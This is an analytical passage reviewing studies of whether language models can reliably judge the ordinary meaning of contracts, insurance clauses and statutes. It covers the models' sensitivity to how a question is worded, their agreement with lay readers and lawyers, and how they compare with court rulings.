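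*Trident* shows how hard it is to turn a number into a finding about ambiguity. The borrowers had signed a note stating that they "shall not have the right to prepay". California law let them introduce outside evidence only if the text was "reasonably susceptible" to their reading. Arbel and Hoffman asked three models many times to rate that reading from 0 to 100, and the average rating was about 41. They think this suggests the text was clear enough to exclude outside evidence.

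But 41 is a high score for a reading that the text supposedly rules out. A clause can be reasonably susceptible to a reading that most people would reject, and Arbel and Hoffman concede that their method does not set that threshold. The article also describes the question put to the models in two ways, as whether the parties intended to permit early repayment and as whether the language could bear that reading. Someone could sensibly think the first unlikely and still answer "yes" to the second.

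In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo's token probabilities to classify the disputed text in eight Ninth Circuit cases as ambiguous or unambiguous. The result differed from the court's in half of the cases, as a coin toss would on average. With only eight cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Some of the mismatch may come from the courts, because, as Scher notes, judges differ over how clear a text must be to count as unambiguous.

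### Twenty wordings of one question

Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that a leading prompt can push a model toward the answer someone wants. They tried a remedy on the contract dispute in *Ellington v. EMI*. In 1961 the musician Duke Ellington and his record company agreed to split foreign revenue equally after deducting the fees of outside companies abroad. The contract also bound the company's "other affiliates". Decades later, EMI was using its own foreign affiliates and deducting their fees before paying the estate. Ellington's grandson sued, but New York's highest court held that the phrase covered only affiliates that existed when the parties signed.

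GPT-4 wrote 20 versions of the question from a summary of the case and a sample question. Three models then answered each version ten times at temperature 1, giving 200 answers per model. A "yes" always meant agreement with the court, but the models' most common answer was "no," so a tendency to answer "yes" cannot explain the result. The answers from Llama-2, an open-source model, were somewhat more favorable to EMI's argument.

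The wording of the sample question is a bigger concern. Its two options were that the phrase "naturally" includes only existing affiliates or that it "potentially" encompasses later ones. The second option is easier to accept, because a phrase can potentially cover something it does not naturally cover. If the 20 versions kept that contrast, they were all biased toward the grandson's reading.

Arbel and Hoffman report this check only for *Ellington*, so the article does not show whether the answer in *Famiglio* would change with rewording. The models are also old. Hoffman dates the work to 2023 and 2024, "so many generations ago", in the American Arbitration Association interview *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*.

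### From twenty wordings to 2,000

Choi knew these methods well. Arbel and Hoffman had built on his earlier work, which used embeddings to measure the clarity of legal texts. When Cottin (2025) shared Choi's new paper in *Bonnes pratiques en documentation* in April 2025, it was called *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. The later title, *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, limits the claim to models as their makers supply them.

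Choi had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and measured the relative probability of the two possible answers, which is the probability of one answer divided by the sum of both. If a model gives "first" a probability of 0.30 and "second" 0.50, with the rest spread over other words, the relative probability of "second" is 0.50/0.80, or 0.625. This measure involves no random draw, so if the same model produces a different figure for another paraphrase, the wording is probably the cause.

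Kieffaber (2025) writes in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead* that Choi showed a chatbot will give "totally different legal answers" depending on the phrasing, with a different answer "every time". "Every time" cannot be literally true when there are only two possible answers. Where the model's probabilities fall also matters to a judge. If the relative probability of "second" ranges from 0.55 to 0.95 across the paraphrases, the model favors Jennie under every wording, though with varying strength. A range from 0.30 to 0.70 is just as wide, but Mark wins under some wordings.

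Purushothama and colleagues report that Choi's results also varied with the choice of model, its training and the processing of its output. A judge who asks a chatbot rarely controls its training and may not consider how its output is processed. Outside law, Gambardella, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research*, also found substantial instability when models evaluated texts for business research. They traced it to the phrasing of prompts, the context, sampling, how researchers extracted answers, and disagreement between models.

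*Flaw or Artifact* (2025) describes a test in which merely changing the labels on multiple-choice options from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four models. As the title suggests, some of this sensitivity may be an artifact of how researchers evaluate models. The warning about "The first filing would not control" also applies to relative probabilities, because the opening words of an answer may not match its conclusion.

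Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes an experiment closer to Newsom's question. Carissa Chen, a doctoral student in economics who is also studying law, tested whether popular models could pass as an "ordinary reader" of legal texts and concluded that they are less stable than many people assume.

### Do the paraphrases ask the same question?

A rewording that changes the facts should change the answer. Claude 3.5 had to reword each dispute 2,000 times, and some of those rewordings very likely changed the substance. In the Famiglios' case, a paraphrase might replace "withdraws" with "reconciles with the other spouse and withdraws", which adds a reason to think the first petition no longer mattered. Another might change the question to which filing "ended" the marriage, which strongly suggests the answer. In *Ellington*, a careful lawyer might answer "no" to "does the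 phrase include later affiliates" and "yes" to "could it include them".

Some of the spread in Choi's results may therefore be warranted. Researchers could estimate how much by having people mark the paraphrases that changed the question, then recalculating the spread without them. A better way would be to give lay readers the same paraphrases, since survey respondents also react to wording. If their answers varied as much as the model's, the model would be no less stable than the public. Purushothama and colleagues limited the problem by writing their variants by hand to keep the content fixed.

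The objection has less force against the rest of Choi's findings. If two models favor opposite sides when given the same paraphrase, a change in the question cannot be the reason. Nor can it be the reason when a model's printed answer and its token probabilities favor different sides.

It also doesn't help a judge much in practice. Judges have to summarize the facts and choose the verbs themselves, and they may not notice when they have made the question easier for one side. Arbel and Hoffman didn't flag the contrast between "naturally" and "potentially" in their own example. When answers vary because of small changes in substance, the questions are more at fault than the model, but the variation can still affect who wins.

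### A reply from the makers of a classifier

Kieffaber and his co-authors accept Choi's criticism of language models. In their reply in the *SMU Law Review Forum*, they propose using a classifier, a program that sorts an input into one of a fixed set of categories. They recommend Arbitrus, which they built. They put it through what they call a "mini-Choi test" and report "perfect consistency across all prompt variants" and no hallucinations.

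They tested their own product and have an obvious interest in the result. Avoiding hallucinations is also less impressive for a classifier than for a chatbot, because a classifier returns only a category and so can't invent a case or a dictionary definition.

Perfect consistency would have a drawback if some of the variants changed the substance. A classifier that gave the same answer whether or not the Famiglios had reconciled might be failing to account for a fact that a court would consider important. Its makers would also have to choose its training data. A classifier trained on judicial decisions might predict courts' rulings well without predicting how the public reads a contract. Training it to match ordinary meaning would require lay readers' answers, which most disputes lack.

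Kieffaber and his co-authors argue that a judge's highest purpose is "amendable consistency", so by their standard Choi's test directly measures how fit a program is to judge. Consistency matters to parties who want to know their obligations before they go to court, but a consistent program can still misread a clause.

### What averaging can fix

Arbel and Hoffman recommend that judges look at the general trend across many prompts and publish the different results. An average over many paraphrases depends much less on any one of them. Averaging also makes manipulation harder, because a lawyer can no longer search through 2,000 wordings and show the court only the most favorable one.

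Suppose 40% of lay readers would answer "yes" to a question, and a model's relative probability for "yes" averages 80% over all reasonable wordings of it, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If a judge picks paraphrases at random and averages the model's probabilities, the typical sampling error of that average is 20 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of paraphrases.

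| Paraphrases averaged | Typical error from the choice of wordings | Gap between the model's overall average and lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 40 points |
| 20 | 4.5 points | 40 points |
| 2,000 | 0.4 points | 40 points |

Two judges who each averaged a model's answers to 2,000 paraphrases would get almost the same number, and both would misjudge the public's answer by 40 points. They might even trust the wrong number more because their results agreed.

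The calculation also assumes that the paraphrases are a fair sample of reasonable questions. If they are all rewordings of one slanted question, averaging the answers preserves the slant. A lawyer could then manipulate the original question instead of the individual prompts, or choose the model that writes the paraphrases. Choi found that results also vary with the model that answers, and each model's average can be stable but differ from the others'.

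An average can also hide differences between wordings that matter to a judge. A result of 60% could mean that the model gave "yes" a probability of about 60% under every wording, or that it gave "yes" nearly 100% under 60% of the wordings and nearly 0% under the rest. In the second case, the judge should read the paraphrases to find out what separates the two groups. They may differ in a fact that the parties dispute, or only in punctuation.

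## Insurance claims: fifteen models and GPT-5 against lay readers

Choi used 2,000 paraphrases of each dispute to measure how much a model's answers changed, but did not measure how lay readers would answer. For insurance claims, researchers have both kinds of evidence. In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,300 people whether invented policyholders were covered. Researchers have since put these scenarios to 15 language models and adapted them for a test of GPT-5.

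### Three stories for each clause

Waldon and colleagues took their clauses from material that a global insurer publishes for its customers. They wrote 138 short scenarios in 46 sets of three. In each set, they expected most readers to find the first claim covered and the second not covered, and they saw two plausible readings of the third.

Tom's policy, for example, defines wind damage as "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph." In the first story, a wind above that speed damages his roof. In the second, the same wind is blowing while Tom works on the roof, but a ringing phone startles him and he drops his toolbox. In the third, the wind drives waves from a lake into the house. The third claim depends on whether "from" covers damage that the wind caused only through the water.

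The researchers recruited 1,380 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. Each person read one story of each kind, about three different clauses, and answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide". They then estimated how many of 100 participants would agree with them. The researchers removed 34 people who gave the unexpected answer to both easy stories and eight who reported another native language, leaving 1,338. Purushothama and colleagues, who reused the data, give 1,338 in one place and 1,346 in another, which is the count before the eight non-native speakers were removed.

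Each scenario therefore has about 29 answers. The usual margin of error for a sample that small is about 18 percentage points either way, so a 60 to 40 majority could easily reverse in a larger survey.

Readers disagreed even about the easy stories. They answered "yes" 89% of the time when the researchers expected "covered", but answered "no" only 72% of the time when the researchers expected "not covered". In some sets, including one about identity theft, readers gave much the same answers to all three stories. Waldon and colleagues admit they overestimated how many people would share their own readings. They also note that several of the unexpected results involved clauses listing what a policy excludes, and that people find negative wording harder to process.

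Waldon and colleagues offer two explanations for the low figure of 72%. Some of the stories may have been less clear than they thought, or some readers may have wanted the policyholder to win. If sympathy influenced the answers, the lay majority reflects more than how people use words, and a model could read a clause as most people do and still disagree with the majority's answer. In an older study by Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, calling an event "pollution" triggered coverage for some participants and excluded it for others, and the two groups' answers did not differ. Waldon and colleagues did not repeat that check.

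### How many people agree with me?

Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson found that people overestimate how many others share their reading, but they used only four scenarios about two terms. Waldon and colleagues set out to test whether the finding held more widely, and registered their methods and analyses in advance.

On the disputed stories, participants overestimated agreement with their own answer by an average of 15.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.1 to 16.5). With the average error, someone whose answer was shared by half the others would have guessed that about 65% shared it. The average guess rose by only about two points for every ten-point rise in actual agreement. As a result, people in a small minority greatly overestimated agreement, while people in a large majority sometimes guessed slightly too low. Those who answered "yes" expected about ten points more agreement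 than those who answered "no".

This error can decide a case. Under a rule called *contra proferentem*, a court that finds a contract unclear reads it in favor of the party that did not write it, which in insurance is nearly always the policyholder. A judge who wrongly believes that almost everyone shares his reading will find the clause clear and not apply the rule. Such a judge already has his own reading, so a model would help him most by estimating how divided readers are.

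Waldon and colleagues tried to get that estimate from davinci-003, the OpenAI model whose token probabilities Arbel and Hoffman charted for the Famiglios' divorce. They had it complete a sentence about how many of 100 randomly chosen English speakers would find the claim covered, using a word such as "sixty" or "ninety". It produced "ninety" 64% of the time and "eighty" 34% of the time, and R-squared was 0.19. Adding nine other scenarios and their human results to the prompt raised R-squared to 0.33, but the model's estimates were still too high.

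One of its worst errors concerned Cam, whose policy covers "damage caused by a storm". Lightning hits a power plant and cuts off his electricity. He takes a candle to the attic to reset the circuit breaker, drops it and burns most of the roof. Only 3% of readers, probably a single person, thought the policy covered the damage. Even with the nine examples, the model's most frequent guess was "ninety". A court relying on that guess would have believed that nearly everyone thought Cam was covered.

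### Nine questions about the same claim

Purushothama and colleagues presented their experiment in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They tested 15 models on all 138 scenarios. Eight were versions of Meta's Llama 3 with between one billion and 70 billion weights. The others were GPT-2 from 2019, GPT-4, two OLMo models, two of Google's Gemma models, and the same Ministral-8B whose answer about trampolines had reversed. Most of the models came in pairs, a base model and an instruction-tuned version.

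Each prompt gave the clause and the story, then asked a question that began with how ordinary speakers would understand the disputed phrase. The researchers wrote nine variants of that question by hand. They set the temperature to zero and took each judgment from the token probabilities. To check this method, they read all 1,242 replies that the base version of Llama-70B wrote out and found the method clearly wrong in ten.

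For each model and scenario, at least five of the nine judgments must agree. The last column of the table shows how often each variant produced the opposite of the majority judgment, calculated from the researchers' counts for all 15 models.

| Question, for the contractor John | Reply meaning "covered" | Judgment opposite to the model's majority |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | yes | 9% |
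| Is John covered, no or yes? | yes | 13% |
| Is John not covered, yes or no? | no | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | yes | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | no | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | no | 61% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | yes | 44% |
| A. John is covered. B. John is not covered. | A | 39% |
| A. John is not covered. B. John is covered. | B | 24% |

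The plain question was the safest. The multiple-choice results weaken Arbel and Hoffman's suggestion that a model's choice among numbered options would be a cleaner test than the first word of a sentence. The options here were lettered, and the models gave the minority judgment far more often when "covered" came first than when it came second.

### Models that answer without reading

On the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models gave the same answer for at least 127 of the 138 scenarios. Both versions of Llama-1B answered that every claim was covered, and the tuned version of Llama-8B answered that none was. Most lay readers considered the claim covered in 84 scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues compare these models to a stopped clock and doubt that their answers reflect the scenarios at all.

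Instruction tuning changed the models' answers greatly, but in no consistent direction. It raised the number of claims Gemma classified as covered from 39 to 131 and lowered Llama-8B's number from 80 to zero.

These reversals are a problem for Newsom's argument from training text. Gemma had learned from the same body of writing before and after tuning, yet tuning changed its judgment on at least 92 of the 138 claims. If its answers summarized how people use words, further training in answering questions should not have changed two-thirds of them. A defender of Newsom could reply that a base model is bad at answering questions, so its 39 "covered" judgments were not a good summary of usage. That may be right, but then a judge has to trust the tuning as well as the training text.

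### How often the judgment flips

The models almost never gave the same judgment across all nine variants. Of the 2,070 pairs of a model and a scenario, only nine were unanimous, five of them from GPT-4. If each judgment had been a coin toss, about eight pairs would have been unanimous.

The comparison with coins makes the models look worse than they are. Unanimity is a strict standard, because one mistake on the most confusing variant is enough to fail it. To keep the same judgment across the variants, a model must also reverse its reply several times. A program that always printed "yes" and always picked option A would split five to four on every scenario, as the tuned version of Llama-1B did on 129 of the 138 scenarios. GPT-4 was much more consistent, with only one or two of its nine judgments differing from the rest on 120 scenarios.

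*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which takes the optimists' side, objects that Choi reports the spread of a model's answers but not how often its verdict flips. The objection is fair because courts act on the verdict. The counts in the nine-variant experiment give a rough flip rate for insurance claims. A judge who picked one of the nine variants at random would have received the opposite of GPT-4's majority answer about 18% of the time. For all 15 models together, the figure is 32%, only slightly below the 36% expected from coin tosses.

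Some of this inconsistency comes from the questions. No judge would ask a chatbot whether it disagrees with the statement that John is not covered. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that this wording is hard for people too, and kept it to see how models handle convoluted sentences. But the people in the 2023 survey answered only one plainly worded question, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves on the other eight. A fair test of stability would have measured that as well.

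The researchers repeated the count without the four worst variants, which produced 67% of the minority judgments. Three of these ask about agreement or disagreement and contain a negative, and the fourth is the multiple-choice question with "covered" first. On the remaining five variants, about a third of the model-scenario pairs were unanimous (699 of 2,070), and GPT-4 was unanimous on 92 of 138 scenarios. A judge who picked one of these five at random would have received an answer that differed from GPT-4's majority answer about 7% of the time.

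Dropping variants because they did badly favors the models, so these figures are generous. The five remaining variants are questions a lawyer might really ask, and GPT-4 still changed its judgment for at least one of them on one claim in three. For a judge acting in good faith, 7% may be tolerable, but a lawyer looking for a favorable answer needs only one wording that produces it.

### Agreement with lay readers

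To compare the models with people, the researchers scored each claim from −1 to 1 by subtracting the model's probability of "not covered" from its probability of "covered". They calculated how well this score accounted for the percentage of lay readers who found each claim covered. They also counted how many lay majorities the score could predict, with the cut-off set where the line fitted to the human data crosses 50%.

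The table gives results for six of the models. For each model, R-squared and the share of lay majorities come from the variant that correlated best with the human answers.

| Model | Claims judged covered, plain question | Unanimous on the five easier variants | R-squared | Lay majorities predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 92 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama-70B, tuned | 59 | 21 | 0.52 | 79% |
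| Llama-70B, base | 28 | 95 | 0.25 | 69% |
| Ministral-8B, tuned | 75 | 55 | 0.27 | 69% |
| Gemma-7B, tuned | 131 | 82 | 0.06 | 60% |
| Llama-1B, base | 138 | 109 | 0.01 | 38% |
| Always answering "covered" | 138 | | | 61% |

GPT-4 predicted the majority answer of lay readers in about 115 of 138 scenarios, 31 more than a program that always answers "covered". Seven of the 15 models did worse than that program, even when scored on their best variant with a cut-off taken from the human data. Llama-1B gave the same answer to every rewording of the question in more scenarios than any other model, but its scores were almost unrelated to lay readers' judgments. A judge who tested it only by rewording the question would therefore have overrated it.

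Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) called even the best models weak predictors of human judgments in the one-page abstract of an earlier version, *Not ready for the bench*. In the 2026 version, they call the correlation "at best" moderate. They still consider an error on one claim in six disqualifying for such a tool, and they note that Martínez found similar accuracy, 83%, for GPT-4 on real court cases with a clear lay majority.

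The 83% may overstate GPT-4's accuracy. It depends on a cut-off of −0.25, taken from the survey, which counted a claim as covered even when GPT-4 leaned slightly toward "not covered". A judge has no survey to set a cut-off and has to read the printed answer. Two-thirds of the scenarios were also meant to be easy. On the other hand, with only 29 answers per scenario, the survey must have recorded a few majorities wrongly, and a model could predict those only by luck.

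Lay readers gave the expected answer 89% of the time on one kind of easy story and 72% on the other, and they were more divided on the disputed stories. A reader picked at random would therefore probably agree with the majority somewhat less than 83% of the time. GPT-4 seems to predict the majority's answer about as well as one lay reader, or a little better. That is useful to someone with no intuition about the clause, but a judge already has one reader's intuition and wants to know how other people read it.

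On that question, GPT-4 has the same weakness as the judge. Its scores covered the whole scale, while lay opinion usually did not. The researchers' reported slope and cut-off imply that about 30% of lay readers would still be expected to say "covered" when GPT-4 put nearly all its probability on "not covered". Someone who read the probability as a measure of consensus would therefore think many clauses clearer than they are, the same error Waldon and colleagues found in people.

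The wording of the question affected the models' correlation with readers as well as their verdicts. When GPT-4 was asked whether it disagreed that the person was not covered, its scores fell as more readers found the claim covered, when they should have risen. The same thing happened with the tuned Llama-70B. For one variant, its R-squared was 0.18 but the slope was negative, which R-squared alone does not show.

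### Paint in the bathtub

Purushothama and colleagues give one scenario to illustrate how much GPT-4 could differ from lay readers. Belinda, a sculptor, has home insurance that covers "Escape of Water", defined as damage from "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". The policy gives burst pipes and faulty appliances as examples. Belinda fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and paint seeps through the floor and damages her walls.

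About five of the lay readers (17%) thought Belinda was covered. GPT-4's score was 0.85, so it gave "covered" a probability of at least 0.85. At that score, the fitted line predicts that nearly 80% of readers would agree.

The prompt was misleading. The obvious reason to reject Belinda's claim is that paint isn't water, but the prompt introduced the question of whether she was covered with the words "Considering just how 'internal source' would be understood by ordinary speakers of English". A bathtub on the second floor is plainly an internal source, so a model could reasonably take "just" literally, set aside the question of paint, and answer "yes".

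Survey respondents got no such hint. They read the policy and the story, then answered whether the claim was covered "as it appears in the policy". GPT-4 and the lay readers were therefore answering somewhat different questions, in this scenario and to some degree in all 138. The difference would matter little where the phrase named in the prompt is the only thing in doubt. In Belinda's case it may explain the whole error, or GPT-4 may have overlooked the paint or treated it as close enough to water. Running the scenario again with "flow of water" in place of "internal source", or with the survey's own question, would show which explanation is right.

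This example also matters to judges because a court usually decides which word a dispute is about before it consults any source, as the Eleventh Circuit's judges did with "landscaping". If the judge picks the wrong word, a chatbot may answer a question about it correctly and still give the wrong result for the claim.

### Small models and an old one

The experiment's most serious limit is its choice of models. A judge consulting a chatbot will not use Llama-1B or GPT-2, and GPT-4, the best of the 15, is long out of date. The three chatbots Newsom used in *Deleon* were already newer. None of the 15 was a reasoning model, and the prompts required them to answer immediately, without first working through the clause.

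Purushothama and colleagues chose base models and lightly tuned models to test a belief they find in Newsom's opinions, that training on so much text makes a model a good source of evidence about ordinary meaning. These models suit that question, and the results are strong evidence against the belief. The results are much weaker evidence about what a court would get from a current commercial system, and the researchers accept that their figures may underestimate what models can do.

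Larger models did better. Only GPT-4 and the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama reached an R-squared above 0.5, so it would be wrong to assume that much larger models would fail as the small ones did.

Contamination could instead have raised the models' scores. The scenarios and the human answers have been public since 2023, and the researchers think every model except GPT-2 may have seen them in training. If GPT-4 had learned from the survey, its 83% would overstate how well it reads new clauses. The scenarios are also all about insurance, and their writers never claimed that they represent the disputes that reach court.

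### GPT-5, with and without reasoning

Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) took up several of these problems in *Sense and Sensitivity*, presented at CoNLL, a conference on language learning by computers. They tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning before it answered. This is a better test of reasoning than comparing an old model with a new one, because the two models would also differ in size and training data.

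They adapted the 2023 scenarios and collected new human judgments on them. A model that was finished before the survey cannot have been trained on the new answers, although GPT-5 could still have learned from the original ones. Like the earlier team, they wrote controlled variants of each question instead of having a model paraphrase it, but they used fewer than nine variants.

In a follow-up to their own study, Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in the prompt, but that its correlation with human judgment was still lacking.

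Purushothama and colleagues require a model to be both stable and close to lay readers. The older models failed on both counts, but GPT-5 with reasoning nearly meets the first requirement and falls short of the second. This is the most important result for anyone considering a current chatbot, because a judge who followed Newsom's advice to try several prompts might well get the same answer from GPT-5 every time, whether or not the public agreed with it.

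It makes sense that reasoning would help more with stability. A reasoning model can turn "do you disagree that John is not covered" into "is John covered" before it answers, so all the variants become the same question. But this rewording gives the model no new information about how people read "accessory" or "sudden".

Reasoning might even increase the distance from lay readers in some cases. A model that works through a definition one element at a time reads like a careful claims adjuster, which would have helped with Belinda's paint. But more than a quarter of the lay answers failed to reject claims that the researchers thought no plausible reading would cover, and a stricter reader would disagree with those answers more often. Testing this conjecture would require lawyers' answers to the same scenarios, to see whether GPT-5's answers get closer to the lawyers' as they get further from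 lay readers'.

### The same prompt and a different winner

A model that gives the same answer when a question is reworded may still change its answer when the same question is repeated. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2026), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme gave commercial models a summary of a legal case and asked which party should win. The models reasoned before answering. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the models' answers were significantly unstable even when the model and prompt stayed the same.

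The nine-variant experiment could not have detected this random variation, because it set the temperature to zero and measured probabilities. A judge using an ordinary chatbot cannot do either. Reasoning may increase the variation, since the intermediate steps are partly random and an early step that stresses one fact can lead to a different conclusion.

But Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked who should win a lawsuit, which is a different question from Newsom's. Answering it requires a view on every issue in the case, including procedure, precedent and the strength of the evidence, and nothing indicates that they chose cases about the meaning of words. A model's answers might vary on a close lawsuit but stay consistent on whether a GPS unit is a car accessory. Their result is a good reason to repeat any query several times, but it does not show how often answers about a single word would change.

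### After GPT-5

Searches found no study that compares a model newer than GPT-5 with lay readers on the meaning of a legal text. The closest evidence on rewording comes from *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on 350 families of reworded logic problems, some with double negatives.

| Measure | Mini, without reasoning | Mini, with high reasoning | Full model, without reasoning | Full model, with high reasoning |
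|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the base questions | 98.9% | 96.0% | 98.9% | 92.9% |
| Families answered consistently | 60.3% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Double negation | 84.6% | 92.3% | 93.1% | 95.4% |

The smaller model became far more consistent when it used reasoning, as *Sense and Sensitivity* would suggest. Without reasoning, it answered nearly all the base questions correctly but was consistent on only three in five families, so a judge who tried one plain wording would not have noticed the inconsistency. Double negatives also caused much less trouble than they had for the 15 older models, so the worst figures in the nine-variant experiment are probably out of date.

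Reasoning did not make the larger model more consistent overall. Its consistency improved on most kinds of question but fell from 92% to 20% on those about quantifiers, words such as "all" and "some". Without the quantifier questions, it rose from 85.7% to 97.7%. Legal texts contain many quantifiers, and an average could hide a large drop on one type of wording. However, these percentages do not necessarily apply in court, because logic problems have correct answers, while the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" depends on usage.

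Results from constitutional law are less encouraging. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) reports about 196,000 evaluations of 19 models, including reasoning models, on arguments about constitutional questions. The models labeled fewer than 70% correctly, and logically irrelevant features of the arguments influenced them heavily. Some mid-sized models without reasoning did better than the open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models. Reasoning evidently does not remove every kind of sensitivity to how a question is presented.

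*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models with human respondents on 25 questions about what is reasonable, another standard that courts often apply. The models' answers broadly matched the human ones but varied less. On 19 of the questions, a statistical test showed that the models tended to answer higher or lower than people, though the shift was extreme on only four. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of all possible pairings. The models also appeared to favor governments and corporations more than people did.

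This is indirect evidence about insurance policies, because what is reasonable and what a word means are different questions. If its main findings carried over to policies, models that vary less than people would understate how divided the public is, and *contra proferentem* depends on recognizing that division. The models' lean toward corporations would also favor the insurer, in disputes where many lay readers seem to favor the policyholder.

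## 180 litigated disputes: models, judges, lawyers and lay readers

Martínez took his questions from 180 real cases and put them to lawyers, non-lawyers and language models. A judge had already decided each case, so Martínez could compare the answers of all four groups. Searches found no other study that makes this comparison. Waldon and colleagues surveyed no lawyers, and they invented their insurance scenarios, so no court had ruled on them.

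His article contains two studies. In the first, he examines whether judges who claim to follow a text's plain meaning read it as other people do. In the second, he examines whether language models could do as well as the judges.

### How he chose the disputes

In every case, a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text and relied on one interpretive tool to reject a rival reading. Martínez took seven pairs from Llewellyn's 1950 list of opposing canons and found ten cases for each side of each pair, 140 in all. For one pair, the court held in ten cases that naming some things excludes others, and in another ten that the things named were only examples. In 20 more cases the court relied on a dictionary, and in the last 20 on precedent or its own analysis of the text.

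He drafted about 360 questions and kept 180, aiming for a mix of state and federal courts, court levels, subjects and kinds of document. He left out cases that involved very long provisions, required a lot of background knowledge (such as complicated tax disputes), or turned on provisions so old that today's readers might understand the words differently. Some of the remaining cases are famous, including *Facebook v. Duguid*, in which Roberts suggested polling 100 ordinary speakers.

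One question comes from *Tate v. Ogg*, a 1938 decision of Virginia's highest court. Participants had to imagine a law against letting "any horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run at large on enclosed lands, and say whether it was unlawful to let a turkey do so. The court had held that the law did not cover turkeys, applying the canon that naming some things excludes others. Another question comes from *United States v. Hawley* (2019), which involved a sentencing rule that counts prior sentences, "including misdemeanor sentences where imprisonment was not imposed". Participants had to say whether the rule also counts misdemeanor sentences that did involve imprisonment. The court had held that it does, treating the phrase as an example.

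Each participant saw eight disputes and, for each one, answered "yes" or "no", rated their confidence and estimated how many other people shared their reading. Martínez recruited non-lawyers through Prolific, in a sample meant to resemble the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and politics. He found lawyers by emailing about 200,000 addresses collected from law firms' websites, bar directories and similar sources, and offered two $500 prizes for the most accurate predictions. He removed anyone who failed either of two comprehension checks, one of which asked whether Hart's rule against vehicles in the park allowed large vehicles.

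That left 4,533 non-lawyers and 2,373 lawyers, or about 200 lay answers and 105 lawyer answers per dispute, many more than in the insurance survey. The main weakness of the lawyer sample is that only a little over 1% of the people he emailed took part, and those who did may be unusually interested in interpretation.

### Where lawyers and lay readers differ

On average, 74.7% of non-lawyers and 77.3% of lawyers chose the more popular answer to a question. With two possible answers, the more popular one gets at least 50%, so lay opinion was about halfway between an even split and unanimity. Participants seem to have underestimated this disagreement, since non-lawyers' confidence in their own answer averaged 86.5% and lawyers' averaged 89.4%.

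| Share choosing the more popular answer | Disputes, non-lawyers | Disputes, lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | 33 | 30 |
| 60–69% | 36 | 33 |
| 70–79% | 40 | 28 |
| 80–89% | 43 | 45 |
| 90% or more | 28 | 44 |

In each of the 180 disputes, a judge had appealed to plain meaning, but in 33 of them more than 40% of non-lawyers disagreed with the lay majority.

Most lay people and most lawyers gave the same answer in 146 disputes (81%) and different answers in 34. Martínez stresses the agreement, which was much greater than the lawyers had expected. But Tobia found that law students and lay people gave very similar answers about "vehicle", which would suggest fewer than 34 differences. Some of the 34 are probably due to chance, because when a group is almost evenly divided, another sample of the same size could easily produce the opposite majority.

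Lawyers and non-lawyers differed most clearly over words of permission and obligation, such as "may" and "shall". In ten disputes, the court had read a permissive word as mandatory or the reverse, and in six of them most lawyers gave a different answer from most non-lawyers. In ten others, the court had kept the two kinds of word distinct, and an average of 94.0% of lawyers agreed with the ruling, compared with 82.2% of non-lawyers. Lawyers seem to distinguish the words more sharply, perhaps because they are trained to. A judge who relies on a lawyer's sense of "shall" may therefore get a different answer from one who polls the public.

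Lay answers could also reflect what people want the law to be, just as answers in the insurance survey may have reflected sympathy for policyholders. To test this, Martínez put 40 of the questions to a new group of non-lawyers. This time the two comprehension checks used laws that most people would dislike, such as a ban on all recycling, and he kept only the 389 people who read both correctly. After he adjusted for education, the group's majority agreed with the courts in 34 of the 40 disputes. Passing the checks shows that these participants could set aside their preferences when reading a text, but not that they always did so.

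### How often the courts agreed

The courts' rulings matched the lay majority in 139 of the 180 disputes (77.2%) and the lawyer majority in 143 (79.4%). If judges picked whichever canon led to the result they wanted, as some of Llewellyn's followers suspect, their rulings should have matched about half the time. Martínez concludes that judges who claim to follow the plain meaning are usually sincere, though fallible. He also found that Democratic and Republican judges reached equally liberal outcomes on average, although GPT-4.1, rather than people, rated how liberal the outcomes were.

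The totals also show how the courts ruled in the 34 disputes where most lawyers and most non-lawyers gave different answers. Each question had only two answers, so in each of these disputes the court agreed with exactly one of the two majorities. Overall, the courts agreed with the lawyers in four more disputes than with the non-lawyers, and that difference can only come from these 34. The courts therefore sided with the lawyers 19 times and with the non-lawyers 15 times. In the other 146 disputes, they agreed with both groups 124 times and with neither 22 times.

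Martínez argues that judges probably read texts as lawyers do, because nearly all judges are former lawyers, and the lawyers he surveyed predicted other lawyers' answers much better than they predicted lay readers' answers. This is plausible, but the rulings hardly support it, because a split of 19 to 15 could easily be chance.

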